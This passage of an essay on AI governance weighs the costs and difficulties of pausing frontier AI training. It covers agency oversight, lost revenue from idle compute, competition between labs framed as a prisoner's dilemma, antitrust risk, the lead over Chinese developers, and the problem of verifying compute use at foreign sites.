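A government agency that can stop any frontier run can also favour some companies over others, or put pressure on one that has displeased the president. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. That would help, but the agency would need expert staff who don't depend on the companies for their information or their next job.

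A full stop would be expensive. If a gigawatt earns $10–12 billion a year, leaving it idle for 60 days loses $1.6–2.0 billion in revenue, while fixed payments for chips and power continue. Pausing only training costs much less when customers are waiting for compute, because the paused chips can serve them. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan shortly before the September pause because it was short of capacity. OpenAI could have used some of the paused chips to serve customers, but whether it did is not publicly known. In a glut, the same pause would leave far more chips idle.

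Competition puts a company that acts alone at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by not slowing down, whatever the others do, although all might prefer to slow down together. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's S-1 in October that Anthropic would accept evaluators on its own but wanted the rest of its pacing plan to apply to the whole industry. The six-week delay a month later went a little further. An agreement between companies carries legal risk, and the calls for a slowdown have already led to an antitrust lawsuit.

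The hardest objection to answer is that foreign rivals could catch up. If only American companies accepted a 126-day delay, they would lose more than half of their average seven-month lead over Chinese developers. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

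An agreement with China would need far better information than satellites provide. Epoch AI's capacity range for Huawei's Horinger site implies that, at 25% utilisation, the site could deliver between 8 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so an outside observer can't be sure whether it could reach California's threshold in that time. To check a limit on training, each country would have to let the other's inspectors see records of the jobs on its largest clusters, which neither has agreed to do.
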